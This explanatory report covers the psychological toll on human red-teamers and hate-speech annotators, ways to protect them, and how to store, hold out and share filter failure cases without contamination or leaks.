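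There is little direct evidence from testers. Only nine of the 67 people Zhang and colleagues surveyed, and seven of the 22 they interviewed, did red teaming. One interviewee had to study white supremacist blogs to imitate their language. Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another tester liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". This suggests that writing the prompts is itself part of the burden, since the model's answers would be just as nasty either way.

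Pendse and colleagues cite this research, along with press accounts, for a long list of symptoms among testers, including poor sleep and nightmares. But Zhang and colleagues reported sleep and nightmares for all 67 respondents together, who on average slept fairly well and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. The testers spent less time on harmful content than the other respondents, with a median of 15 hours a week. In later workshops with 14 content workers, moral injury was among the findings participants agreed with least, though only one participant identified as an AI tester. Pendse and colleagues also note that Anthropic's red-teaming crowdworkers felt positive about the task when the company measured their wellbeing.

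Gillespie and colleagues describe their paper as an essay, not empirical research. It shares a co-author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, with both Zhang and colleagues and Pendse and colleagues, so the three papers are less independent than they might appear. There is enough evidence of guilt among some testers to take it seriously, but nobody has yet shown how common it is, or whether testers fare worse than moderators.

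### Testing for abuse of one's own group

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that assessed testers before and after the work. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on as less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to produce insulting stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

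Participants' distress rose sharply. The average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 participants would have finished more distressed than they began. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing. Their own self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a sense of shame.

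Successful attacks upset participants but also made them proud. One felt sad at reading the insults and pleased to have completed the attack, while another was angry at having done it so well. Some were relieved when the chatbot refused. Failing could also be painful, because a participant whose attacks all failed had to keep presenting regional students as inferior to try again. Another participant felt a bit guilty about passing off other regional students' experiences of discrimination as first-hand. Even so, 14 of the 20 participants said the session was too short.

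The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of eliciting the insults from the effect of reading them. A second group from the same universities could be given the finished transcripts to read. If the people who elicited the text became more distressed than those who only read it, that would be the first good evidence that a tester's role does harm of its own. The measurements also ended the same day, so how long the distress lasted is unknown. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants with signs of earlier trauma, so a less careful recruiter might see worse reactions.

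The people a stereotype targets are often the best at detecting it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of the targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A company that wants a thorough test therefore has a reason to give the work to the people most likely to be hurt by it. A tester whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that a team of white men would be a poor choice, but that reading repeated insults about oneself could do long-term damage. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will rely unfairly on their minority employees.

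Managers can also shift the burden to other workers for reasons unrelated to skill. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. One of the two women interviewed said that her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, because men complained or left and managers considered women more "stable". This is one person's account of one company, but it shows how managers can reduce complaints by reassigning the work without making it less harmful.

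### Secrecy

Testers often can't talk about what they do. Pendse and colleagues note that companies encourage or require them to keep the weaknesses they find confidential, and that many moderators must sign non-disclosure agreements. Moderators who got no public recognition sometimes began to wonder whether being able to do the job meant something was wrong with them.

Some data support this concern, although they come from moderators. In the international group that Gauthier and colleagues studied, people who had told fewer others about their work had somewhat worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. There was no significant relation in the US group. Not talking about the work may worsen symptoms, but people with worse symptoms may also withdraw from their friends.

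Secrecy has a purpose in filter testing, because a tester who describes a successful trick to friends may be showing them how to bypass the filter. Talking to colleagues is safer. Ren and colleagues found that testers often relied on one another for support because most of their companies offered no formal psychological help. But some felt they were adding to their colleagues' distress.

### Text and images

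The most graphic images are probably harder on testers than text is. The testers Ren and colleagues interviewed said that images and video affected them more, particularly when they had to label violent or pornographic material. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have red-teamed AI systems, wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that they would remember one picture of a dead face for far too long. Gauthier and colleagues found that international moderators who tended to think in mental pictures had worse PTSD symptoms, which is at least consistent with images being harder to forget.

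None of these studies properly compares the effects of reading toxic material with those of watching it. The surveys of moderators don't separate people who read from people who watch, and most moderators do both. A fair test would present the same events to some people in words and to others in pictures, and none of the studies did that.

The evidence that text can cause harm is better. Kim and colleagues' participants worked entirely with text, and 45 minutes was enough to upset most of them. A hateful paragraph can also be more personal than a photograph of a stranger. A company that tests a hate speech filter on written posts shouldn't assume that its annotators need less protection than people who review pornography.

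### Changes in belief and judgement

Gillespie and colleagues warn that long exposure may alter people's beliefs, an idea that comes from research on moderators. This could mean several things, of which a darker view of other people is the best supported. The secondary trauma scale that Spence and DeMarco used includes the belief that most people are untrustworthy, and moderators who saw distressing content every day scored higher on the scale as a whole.

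Testers may also come to believe that society despises them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that the chatbot felt like "the whole world" speaking, because it had learned from what people write. Several concluded that others privately agreed with the insults. This changed their view of other people without convincing them that the stereotype was true, though a few participants did start to wonder whether the chatbot was right.

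More alarmingly, annotators who read extremist arguments all day may begin to agree with them. None of these surveys or experiments measured that. Testing for it would require asking annotators about their views before they started and again months later, and comparing them with similar people who labelled harmless material.

Desensitisation is a more ordinary risk, and it also affects the test itself. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud one's judgement. If desensitised annotators label 30 of the 80 missed posts in the running example as harmless, the test then contains 970 hateful posts and 50 misses. The filter's miss rate appears to fall from 8% to about 5%, although the filter has not changed.

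### Academic researchers

Academics who study extremism also read hateful material for long periods, and some of them build the datasets that filter developers use. There is much less direct evidence about them than about moderators. The people Ren and colleagues interviewed included five red-teaming researchers at universities, one of whom described repetitive labelling as mentally exhausting and harmful to health. But these researchers tested AI models, whereas scholars of extremist movements may spend years reading real propaganda.

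Lawyers may be a useful comparison, because they also encounter other people's suffering partly through documents. Spence and DeMarco cite a review which found that secondary trauma was common among lawyers with traumatised clients, and more common among those with greater exposure or a trauma of their own. A doctoral student who reads extremist forums alone for three years probably has more in common with such a lawyer, or with a moderator, than with someone who took part in a 45-minute experiment. Unlike many moderators, the student may have no employer who limits the hours.

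## Protecting testers and annotators

Employers can warn testers and annotators about the material, limit how much of it they read and pay for treatment if they become ill. Researchers have tested few of these measures, so most of the evidence is about what workers ask for and what other professions do.

### What to tell people beforehand

Many annotators are crowdworkers, who find tasks on online platforms and usually have to decide from a short description whether to accept one. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks, 16 in industry and seven at universities. They found no shared standard for what the description should disclose. One designer mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. Another thought that an accurate description of the task was warning enough. A few named hate speech or described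 how the task might affect people.

Some designers kept their warnings vague because they feared that detailed ones would leave them with too few workers. Others worried about priming, where a warning might change how people respond to what they read next. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen the worst of the internet. Designers also faced little risk if they left the warning out. One said that nobody at their company would face consequences, and all the university designers said that ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules on human subjects.

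Priming from a content warning matters much less in a filter test than in a study of people's spontaneous reactions, where it is a reasonable worry, because annotators apply a written definition of hate speech and so already know what they are looking for. The fear that warnings will drive workers away is more realistic, but people who accept a task without knowing what it involves may do it badly. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after an inadequate warning. A worker told another designer that the task had given him PTSD.

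Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees to help design better warnings. Many of the workers wanted to know what the material would contain. The word "sensitive" was nearly useless by itself, since one designer took it to mean private information about workers and another interpreted it based on the warnings shown before Netflix films. A platform executive suggested telling people the odds of seeing a certain kind of content, such as 1 in 100.

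An adequate notice to the annotators in the running example might read:

> You will read up to 50 hateful posts a day, mixed with harmless ones. They are all text. Most insult people because of their race, religion or sex, and about one in ten describes violence. You can skip any post, or stop for the day, and we will still pay you for the whole session.

The notice should also include whom to contact if the work upsets people. For red teamers, it should state whether they will have to write abuse or pretend to be someone who would.

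Neither project measured whether specific warnings reduce distress. *Worker Discretion Advised* cites research in which some content warnings made people more anxious beforehand, especially people with past trauma. The best reason to warn people is therefore to let them decline the work.

### Refusing without losing pay

The freedom to decline a task does little to protect workers who can't afford to lose the pay. One designer in *Locating Risk* told workers that quitting midway would not count against them, but those who quit still forfeited their pay. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, a worker said a task became so stressful that they wanted to skip parts of it, but they felt they had to finish.

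People also can't always predict what they will find unbearable. One worker realised only after viewing a violent fight that they never wanted tasks showing someone getting injured. Annotators therefore need a way to change their minds after giving consent.

Several workers asked for at least partial pay if they stopped because of the content. This would cost the company little, because it could still use the labels they had finished. The platform executive instead proposed letting workers choose between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same pay. That would suit a filter test well, since the test also needs labels for harmless posts.

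If some annotators skip the worst posts, more of those posts will go to the people who never skip. The company can prevent this by applying the same daily limit to everyone and dropping any post that several people have skipped. Losing a handful of posts out of 1,000 would hardly change the miss rate. Skipping should not lower a worker's quality rating, because platforms use these ratings to decide who gets more work.

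The company should also ask people why they left. One designer pointed out that their platform showed its feedback form only at the end of a task, so workers who quit never saw it. Another designer had adapted a survey tool to ask people as they were leaving.

Pay for this work is a harder problem. One of the crowdworkers earned $12.50 an hour, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some designers objected that a high rate would tempt people into tasks that would hurt them. One suggested not advertising the extra money, but that would hide a term of the job from people deciding whether to take it. It would probably be better to pay a good hourly rate for the whole session, whether people read or skip posts. The rate would still attract people who badly need money, but they would lose no pay by skipping a post.

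### Material about an annotator's own group

Kim and colleagues found that people can be badly upset by abuse of their own group. But those people are often the best judges of it. For similar reasons, two designers in *Locating Risk* decided against platform tools that screen workers. One wanted to include marginalised people, and the other wanted workers who would react to the content.

A company can privately ask every annotator which kinds of abuse they would rather not read, without asking why. This is better than guessing from their identity, because a Muslim annotator may be willing to read anti-Muslim posts but unable to cope with posts about self-harm. One crowdworker thought explicit content was almost impossible to avoid on crowdwork platforms, but still wanted them to enforce a refusal of racist content, which had hurt that worker personally.

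The company can also reduce how many toxic posts people from the targeted group have to read. Two annotators from outside the group could read every post first. Someone from the group who has agreed to this work would then read only the posts on which the two disagreed, plus a sample of those both called harmless, since both outsiders may miss the same veiled insult. Managers should record who gets which material. Otherwise, they may not notice if the pornography gradually moves to the women on the team, which a tester told Ren and colleagues had happened at one Chinese company.

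### Daily limits, rotation and breaks

For *STEMTOX*, Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recruited students to label 6,300 memes as toxic or normal, with three people labelling each meme. They gave each student at most 50 memes a day, an unusually strict limit, and held a 15-minute wellbeing session every day.

Under the same limit of 50 readings per person per day, having three annotators label each of the 1,000 hateful posts would take 60 person-days (3,000 readings ÷ 50). A team of three would need 20 working days, and a team of 12 would need five.

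*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which people took about 18 minutes to moderate 100 comments. At that rate, 50 posts would take about nine minutes, a very short day by a moderator's standards, and all 3,000 readings would take about nine hours.

The limit therefore affects the company's schedule more than its budget. If the company pays for a full hour each day, to cover instructions, breaks and a wellbeing session, the 60 person-days would cost $900 at $15 an hour, or $1,800 at $30. Either amount is presumably affordable for a company that can pay to build a filter.

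Nobody seems to have tested whether a limit of 50 posts a day is better than 25 or 200. A daily limit also spreads the reading over more days without reducing the total. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, greater distress was linked mainly to daily exposure, so two sessions of 125 posts a week might be less distressing than five sessions of 50. But the survey covered professional moderators, and nobody has compared the two schedules.

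The company can reduce the total by using a third annotator only when the first two disagree. If the first two agree on 850 of the 1,000 posts, a third opinion could not change the majority on those. The final labels would be the same, but annotators would do 2,150 readings instead of 3,000, or 43 person-days instead of 60.

Rotating people between this work and other tasks spreads the toxic material across a larger team. If harm grows faster than exposure, it is better for 12 people to read a little than for three to read a lot. But if even a short session hurts some people, a larger team will probably include more of them. Rotation is therefore safest when people can easily leave the work.

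Park and colleagues mention a standard recommendation to take a break of seven and a half minutes after every 50 minutes of reviewing. They also describe two attempts to make breaks more restful. Pleasant videos of subjects such as landscapes and baby animals reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents, but cute and relaxing pictures did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text.

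### Blurring images and softening text

Another approach is to change what annotators see. According to Park and colleagues' review of earlier research, reviewers in a trial with greyscale and blurred images felt better and worked just as accurately. In a later trial, reviewers could uncover parts of a blurred image when they needed to, which reduced their distress further. When researchers then tried similar effects on video, blurring and greyscale left accuracy about the same, and reviewers thought making the footage look like a cartoon helped with unpleasant scenes.

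Text is harder to soften because the harm comes from its meaning. Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, a tool that covers the name of the group under attack with a grey box and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. In one example, it replaced "downfall" with "embarrassing moment". Users can click to see the original words.

Park and colleagues tested the tool on 80 Korean speakers with an average age of 24, 11 of whom had moderated online communities. Each person played a moderator for a fictional news site and decided whether to delete or keep 100 real comments, half of them hateful. There were four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, one saw softened wording, and one saw both changes and could click to undo them. Everyone answered questions about their mood and tiredness before and after the task.

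| | Original text | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Mood before and after (−24 to +24, higher is better) | 12.0 to 2.0 | 10.7 to 2.7 | 10.4 to 0.2 | 10.4 to −0.3 |
| Fatigue before and after (higher is worse) | 2.6 to 9.1 | 2.3 to 6.2 | 2.8 to 8.4 | 3.8 to 10.5 |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
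| Share of hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

All three versions of the tool made the comments seem less hateful, by a statistically significant margin. But they did not protect people's mood or energy. Everyone felt much worse afterwards, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

Accuracy did not change significantly either. In their summary, Park and colleagues mention a slight increase in recall, the share of hateful comments that people deleted. The group with both changes deleted 71%, compared with 62% for the group that saw the original text. But the margin of error on that nine-point difference is about plus or minus 17 points, so it is not good evidence of an improvement.

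Still, 15 of the 20 people who read softened wording agreed that the tool had protected their wellbeing. Some also said in interviews that it stopped them from absorbing the commenters' opinions. One person who read the original comments began to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong. Park and colleagues didn't measure anyone's opinions, so this possible benefit remains untested.

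The researchers suggest several reasons why people felt no better. Readers of softened text took about 44% longer, perhaps because they were trying to guess the original words. The session may also have been too short for any benefit to appear. These explanations are plausible, and with 20 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. But a company shouldn't assume that such a tool protects its annotators. At the trial's slower pace, the 3,000 readings would take them about 13 hours instead of nine.

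Rewording has a more basic problem in a filter test. In the trial, people had already marked the offensive phrases, and the researchers had picked the best replacements by hand. A working tool would have to find those phrases itself, and the failure cases are the posts in which software failed to recognise the hate. The tool might, for instance, leave the coded term untouched in 50 of the 80 missed posts. If it did replace the term, whoever analyses the misses would not see the word that got past the filter.

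Hiding the target of a comment can also hide a slur. Participants who had kept some comments wanted to delete them after learning that the grey box covered an insulting name for a group. Softened text with a reveal button therefore seems better suited to labelling obvious abuse than to studying failure cases. Annotators will also differ widely in how often they use the button. Half of the interviewees who had it clicked often because they felt responsible for getting the decision right, but one person revealed an original phrase only twice.

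For images, it makes sense to start with a small, greyscale, blurred version and let annotators choose to see more. Video should start muted, since moderators have said sound makes footage much harder to bear.

### Practices for testers

None of this helps much with red teaming, because blurring can't protect testers from words they have to think up themselves. Pendse and colleagues looked for ideas in professions whose members imitate, imagine or record terrible things.

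Actors sometimes have trouble leaving a part behind. Some who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. Drama teachers therefore recommend "de-roling" (deliberately stepping out of the part) and debriefing (talking with others about how it felt). Actors often do this in a separate room. Because many testers work from home, Pendse and colleagues suggest using a separate username, computer profile or chat application for attacks. A tester playing a racist might also think of the character as another person who works alongside them.

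Photographers and journalists who cover wars treat disturbing images somewhat like radiation, whose effects depend on the dose. They learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more, missing deadlines or feeling sick, and reduce their exposure when these appear. Some mark the start and end of a session with a ritual, such as putting on an imaginary raincoat. Pendse and colleagues draw on therapy and social work to recommend giving people varied cases and reminding them why the work matters.

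They didn't test any of these practices on testers, and no one else seems to have either. The reports about actors are evidence that roles can be hard to shake off, but not that de-roling solves the problem. For a fairly simple test, researchers could repeat Kim and colleagues' 45-minute session with a larger group, have half the participants de-role and debrief while the rest take an ordinary break, and compare the two groups' distress that evening and a week later.

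Until someone does this, employers might as well offer the cheap practices, which seem unlikely to do harm. But they may offer only those, because asking testers to imagine wearing a raincoat costs nothing, while shorter hours and health insurance cost a lot. Pendse and colleagues argue that individual techniques are not enough without changes in how companies employ testers.

Companies can also reduce role-play by giving testers prepared prompts, which one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees preferred, or by automating more of the work. But automation might leave people with only the strangest and worst material. Pendse and colleagues warn that, as automated testing spreads, human testers may have to look for the kinds of content that automated tests don't cover.

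### Counselling and confidentiality

Even when moderators have access to a counsellor, many don't go. According to Pendse and colleagues, some fear that the counsellor will report back to their employer, and others worry about traumatising the counsellor. Some want to forget about work when they get home. In one survey they cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and so were those whose employers made mental health services available. Those who used the services were not significantly less distressed. People who seek counselling are probably more distressed to begin with, so this doesn't prove that counselling fails.

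Employers can deal with some of these obstacles by hiring counsellors who have worked with moderators before and who belong to an independent organisation, and by promising in writing that the organisation will not pass on anything about individuals. Pendse and colleagues also suggest writing exercises for people who don't want to describe what they saw, and paying current or former moderators to support their peers.

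Crowdworkers usually have much less help. A few task designers give out a helpline number, but a worker in *Worker Discretion Advised* thought this was mostly for show because nobody would call, and that whoever sets the task should provide the help. One platform employee said their company had made mental health professionals available for a red-teaming task.

Support should also continue after people leave. An annotator who works for five days may start sleeping badly in the second week, when the company is no longer in contact with them. The company could pay for a fixed number of sessions with an independent counsellor, which the annotator could use at any time in the following year. There is no good evidence on how long such cover should last, but it would be inexpensive for a small team.

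Confidentiality agreements can discourage testers from seeking support. They help keep bypasses secret, but a counsellor doesn't need to know the wording of a prompt. A company can forbid testers to reveal prompts, techniques or the text of failure cases, while explicitly allowing them to discuss the general nature of the material and its effects on them with a clinician, a lawyer, a union or their family. Pendse and colleagues think that existing agreements may not cover emotional experiences, so testers from different companies could meet to talk about them. But a worker who fears a lawsuit is unlikely to rely on this uncertain reading, so it is better to put the permission in the contract.

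### Pay and outsourcing

Low pay weakens most of these protections. Someone who needs tonight's pay for rent won't skip posts if skipping means earning less, and someone without health insurance may not be able to see a psychiatrist. Pendse and colleagues mention a moderator who had to ask full-time employees at her company for money to pay for an appointment.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 people in the United States who train and test AI systems, mostly for contractors. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The publisher is a trade union that wants to recruit these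 workers, and its respondents may be unhappier than average. Even so, the insurance figure in particular suggests that many could not easily get treatment.

The best-known case of underpaid annotators involves a moderation filter. Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), published in TIME, revealed that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco company that calls itself an "ethical AI" business and says it has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reports that they were paid $1.32 to $2 an hour to go through tens of thousands of lines of text. OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped it develop a tool that tags problematic content.

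Sama later began a pilot project to label images for OpenAI. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that the images included child sexual abuse, rape and other material that is illegal in the United States. Sama soon cancelled all its work for OpenAI, citing concerns about the content and the law. Its employees heard instead that the company wanted to avoid more bad publicity after TIME's investigation of its work for Facebook.

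### Lawsuits and settlements

In 2020, without admitting wrongdoing, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former US moderators who had sued over PTSD and other psychological harm. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis were to receive more. Facebook also promised better access to counselling, and tools that would mute sound and show video in black and white.

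The main lawsuits since then have been in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022. In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and announced it was closing its moderation centre in Nairobi, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The dismissed workers brought a second case that March. They sought $1.6 billion, according to TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024). Some told the Associated Press they had watched horrific content for eight hours a day for about $414 a month, as ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports. They accused Sama of doing little to provide professional counselling.

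Facebook and Sama have defended their employment practices. Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it has no branch in the country and did not employ the moderators, according to heise online's *Meta faces complaints from African content moderators in Kenya*. The employment court rejected this argument in February 2023. An attempt to settle out of court collapsed in October 2023, when the moderators' lawyer accused Facebook of insincerity, and Meta lost its appeals in September 2024.

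In June 2023 the court made an interim order on the moderators' care. Foxglove (2023), a British campaign group that supports them, reported that the judge called the work "inherently hazardous" and told Facebook and its contractors to provide proper psychological and medical care in place of "wellness counselling". The distinction matters because a wellness session may be pleasant without treating PTSD. But the order was hard to enforce, and DW's *Kenya* reports that the court later found that Meta was not in contempt.

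In February 2026 the court postponed its rulings in both cases. That April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to a brief summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The summary leaves unclear whether the ruling settled how much compensation, if any, they will get.

### What unions want

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, TIME's reporting on Facebook's moderators in Kenya also led some of them to vote to form a union. In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi. Their demands include limits on exposure to traumatic material, realistic quotas and lasting mental health support. The Communications Workers of America wants data workers to be able to organise without fear of breaking confidentiality agreements. Pendse and colleagues imagine something like an actors' union for red teamers, which could negotiate minimum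 debriefing times and arrange health insurance for people who move between short contracts.

Unions could be especially useful for enforcing precautions that otherwise depend on a manager's goodwill. A manager who announces a limit of 50 posts a day can easily abandon it before a launch. Workers who can complain together are in a better position to object than one crowdworker who fears a bad rating.

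Companies that hire contractors can write the same precautions into the contract. The company in the running example could require a daily limit, paid breaks, full pay for skipped posts, a minimum wage well above the local one and independent counselling, and then ask the annotators whether they received them. It may also have a legal reason to do so, since the Kenyan court reasoned that Meta could be liable partly because the moderators used its technology and had to meet its targets for performance and accuracy. A company that gives a contractor 1,000 hateful posts, its own labelling software and a speed target may find it hard to argue that it isn't responsible for the annotators.

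## Storing failure cases and controlling who uses them

Most people on the project need only the spreadsheet of scores and labels, so the company can store the text of the 80 missed posts separately, linked to the spreadsheet only by item number.

### Locks, logs and deletion dates

Encryption protects stored failure cases if somebody steals a disk or a backup. It doesn't prevent misuse by employees who have permission to open the file, because the system decrypts the text for them. To control that risk, the company needs a short list of named users, a separate login for each, and a log of what they open and export.

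UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, shows how such controls can fail. Approved researchers analyse the data, with names removed, on an online platform. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes three offers to sell its data on a Chinese shopping website. In two cases, someone who wasn't registered for the project had used a registered researcher's login. The platform blocked downloads of records about individuals but let researchers download their results, and nobody checked whether the results contained such records. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed all three listings, and it learned of them from an anonymous tip. It believes nobody bought the data.

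A log is useful only if someone reads it. For a file this small, the company could set an automatic alert for any export of more than ten posts and have someone outside the filter team check the log every month. If one login is active in two places at once, colleagues are probably sharing it.

The company should also set a deletion date when it creates the file, because nobody will have much reason to set one later. Copies in backups and on laptops make deletion difficult. The company can partly solve this by encrypting the posts with their own key and destroying the key on the deletion date, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Copies that someone has already decrypted and saved will stay readable. UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data before it tightened its rules in 2024, on condition that they delete the data when their projects ended. About 700 institutions have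 not confirmed that they did.

The company also needs a rule about which teams may train on the posts. The filter team may, since the posts exist for that purpose. A team that builds a chatbot should not train it to imitate them, because training on harmful examples can undo a model's safeguards. People could easily break this rule by accident, for instance by copying a whole folder into a training set, so the company should search each training set for the posts before using it.

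### Why a repaired filter needs new test posts

Suppose the company retrains its filter on the 80 misses and then tests it on the same 1,000 posts. The filter catches them all, so its miss rate appears to have fallen from 8% to zero. But it may have learned to recognise the coded term in 50 of the misses and memorised the other 30. In that case, it would still miss about 3% of new hateful posts, which can't be detected by testing it on the old ones.

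The solution is a held-out set, meaning test items that nobody uses for training. With 500 fresh posts, the company would find about 15 misses, which gives an estimated miss rate of 3% with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Next time, it can set aside half of its posts before anyone reads the misses, but the developers would then have only about 40 failure cases to learn from instead of 80.

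MOCHA, a collection of prompts that ask a model for malicious code, has 10,084 prompts for training, 200 for choosing between model versions and 200 for the final test. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such collections, reports that training on MOCHA increased refusals by up to 36% on prompts of the same kind and up to 32.4% on other collections. The increase on other collections is better evidence of a real repair, because prompts from a single source tend to share phrasing that a model can learn.

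A random split of hateful posts has a similar weakness. If posts with the same coded term end up in both halves, the held-out half tests whether the filter has learned that term, but not whether it can handle new ones. Some of the held-out posts should therefore come from a later month.

Developers can make a held-out set unreliable even without training on it. Suppose they test 20 versions of a filter, all with a true miss rate of 8%, on the same 500 posts. If the versions made independent mistakes, the best-scoring one would appear to miss only about 5.7%. Versions of one filter share many mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but it grows with each version tested. Someone outside the filter team should hold the posts and give the developers only the miss rate. Once the developers read the missed posts to find out what went wrong, the company needs another set.

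### How often test items end up in training data

If the company publishes its held-out posts, other developers may train on them without noticing. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a formula for this. If q is the probability that a document collected for training is a test item, and a developer collects N documents, then:

probability of at least one test item = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−qN)

If one in 100 million documents contains a test item, a developer who collects 300 million documents has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the expected number is only three, which would hardly affect a test of 500 posts, so the danger comes from websites that copy the whole file.

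Measurements of such contamination vary widely. *FLUX* (2026) found that 243 of about 62 million documents overlapped with nine common tests, and that those 243 contained material from 517 test items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that about 820,000 of 630 million rows of training data (0.13%) shared a 13-word string with one of 12 tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites research that found contamination of up to 91.8% on popular tests. It also warns that people copy new tests quickly, and that even gated tests can leak indirectly, for instance when developers train one model on another's output.

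There is good evidence that contamination inflates test scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which models did better on tests after researchers deliberately added the test items to their training data. The evidence is weaker for moderation filters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters and reports that performance fell by as much as 57.2% on prompts from outside public test sets, but the new prompts may simply have been harder.

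The usual checks for contamination also work badly on short posts. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) breaks each test item into 50-character strings and calls the item "dirty" if at least 80% of them appear in the training data. Many of HateCheck's sentences are too short to contain more than a few such strings, and a search for 13-word strings would miss most of the sentences. A company with short posts should instead search for each whole post, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

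### Gates and use agreements

Sharing failure cases with outsiders can still be worthwhile. Other platforms' filters probably have the same gaps, and university researchers may find a way to detect sarcasm that the company's engineers haven't.

The usual method is a gated dataset, which people have to ask to download. Many collections lack even this protection. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* examined 13 collections of prompts for malicious code and found that anyone could download all of them and that none had a policy for taking material down.

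Gates can also be weaker than they sound. Many developers share models and datasets on Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* says that gated access is by default granted to anyone who agrees to share contact details, though owners can choose to review requests by hand. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that a username and email address are often enough to access gated models. Such a gate deters automated copying and gives the owner a list of people to contact, but it won't stop someone who gives a false name.

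*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a report on weaknesses in language models, sets stricter conditions. Anyone can read its sanitised templates, but only peer reviewers, the affected companies' security teams and accredited labs can request the full prompts. Their access expires, and the files carry watermarks. For a file of posts, the watermark could be a few harmless invented posts, different for each recipient. If a copy appeared online, the company could tell which recipient's copy it was.

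Nobody seems to have measured how often people repost gated datasets, but there is evidence about datasets that their creators tried to withdraw. MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of photographs of faces, was still available on a file-sharing site after its withdrawal, according to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020). *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a count of hundreds of uses of withdrawn datasets in published papers. Withdrawal can even attract attention. After someone removed a dataset of one million posts from the social network Bluesky, 404 Media reported that several much larger ones had replaced it. A gate must therefore be in place before the first download. When a company withdraws a file, it should leave a public page with the reason and an instruction to stop using the file, as *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends.

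Use agreements forbid recipients from passing on the material or using it for other purposes. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well licence terms last by tracing 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. Permissive licences reached the application in 95% of cases, but every category of licence with real obligations reached it in under 7%. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and stated a licence, 314 had dropped the model's licence, which restricts harmful uses.

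This is discouraging, but Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels, not behaviour, so it doesn't mean that 314 developers misused the model. Nobody had signed these public licences, so an agreement between the company and five named researchers would be much easier to enforce. It should still specify an end date, a duty to confirm deletion and a right to check, and somebody at the company has to follow up when the date passes.

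### Sharing less than the full text

A company can also release its labels without the posts. *Harm or Humor* (2026) does this for some memes that came from a restricted collection, so anyone who wants the pictures has to apply to the original owners. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, gives web addresses instead of text, plus a hash of each text, which is a short code that software calculates from it. If a researcher downloads a page and gets a different hash, the text has probably changed.

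*The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (2024) warns that copies of a dataset rebuilt from a list of web addresses can differ depending on when people download them. For hate speech, the posts that disappear are probably those that moderators found easiest to recognise, so a rebuilt test may be harder than the original. Sharing only addresses also does little to protect failure cases. If the 80 posts are still online, someone trying to evade the filter can use the list to find them. A red team's outputs were never online, so they can't be shared this way.

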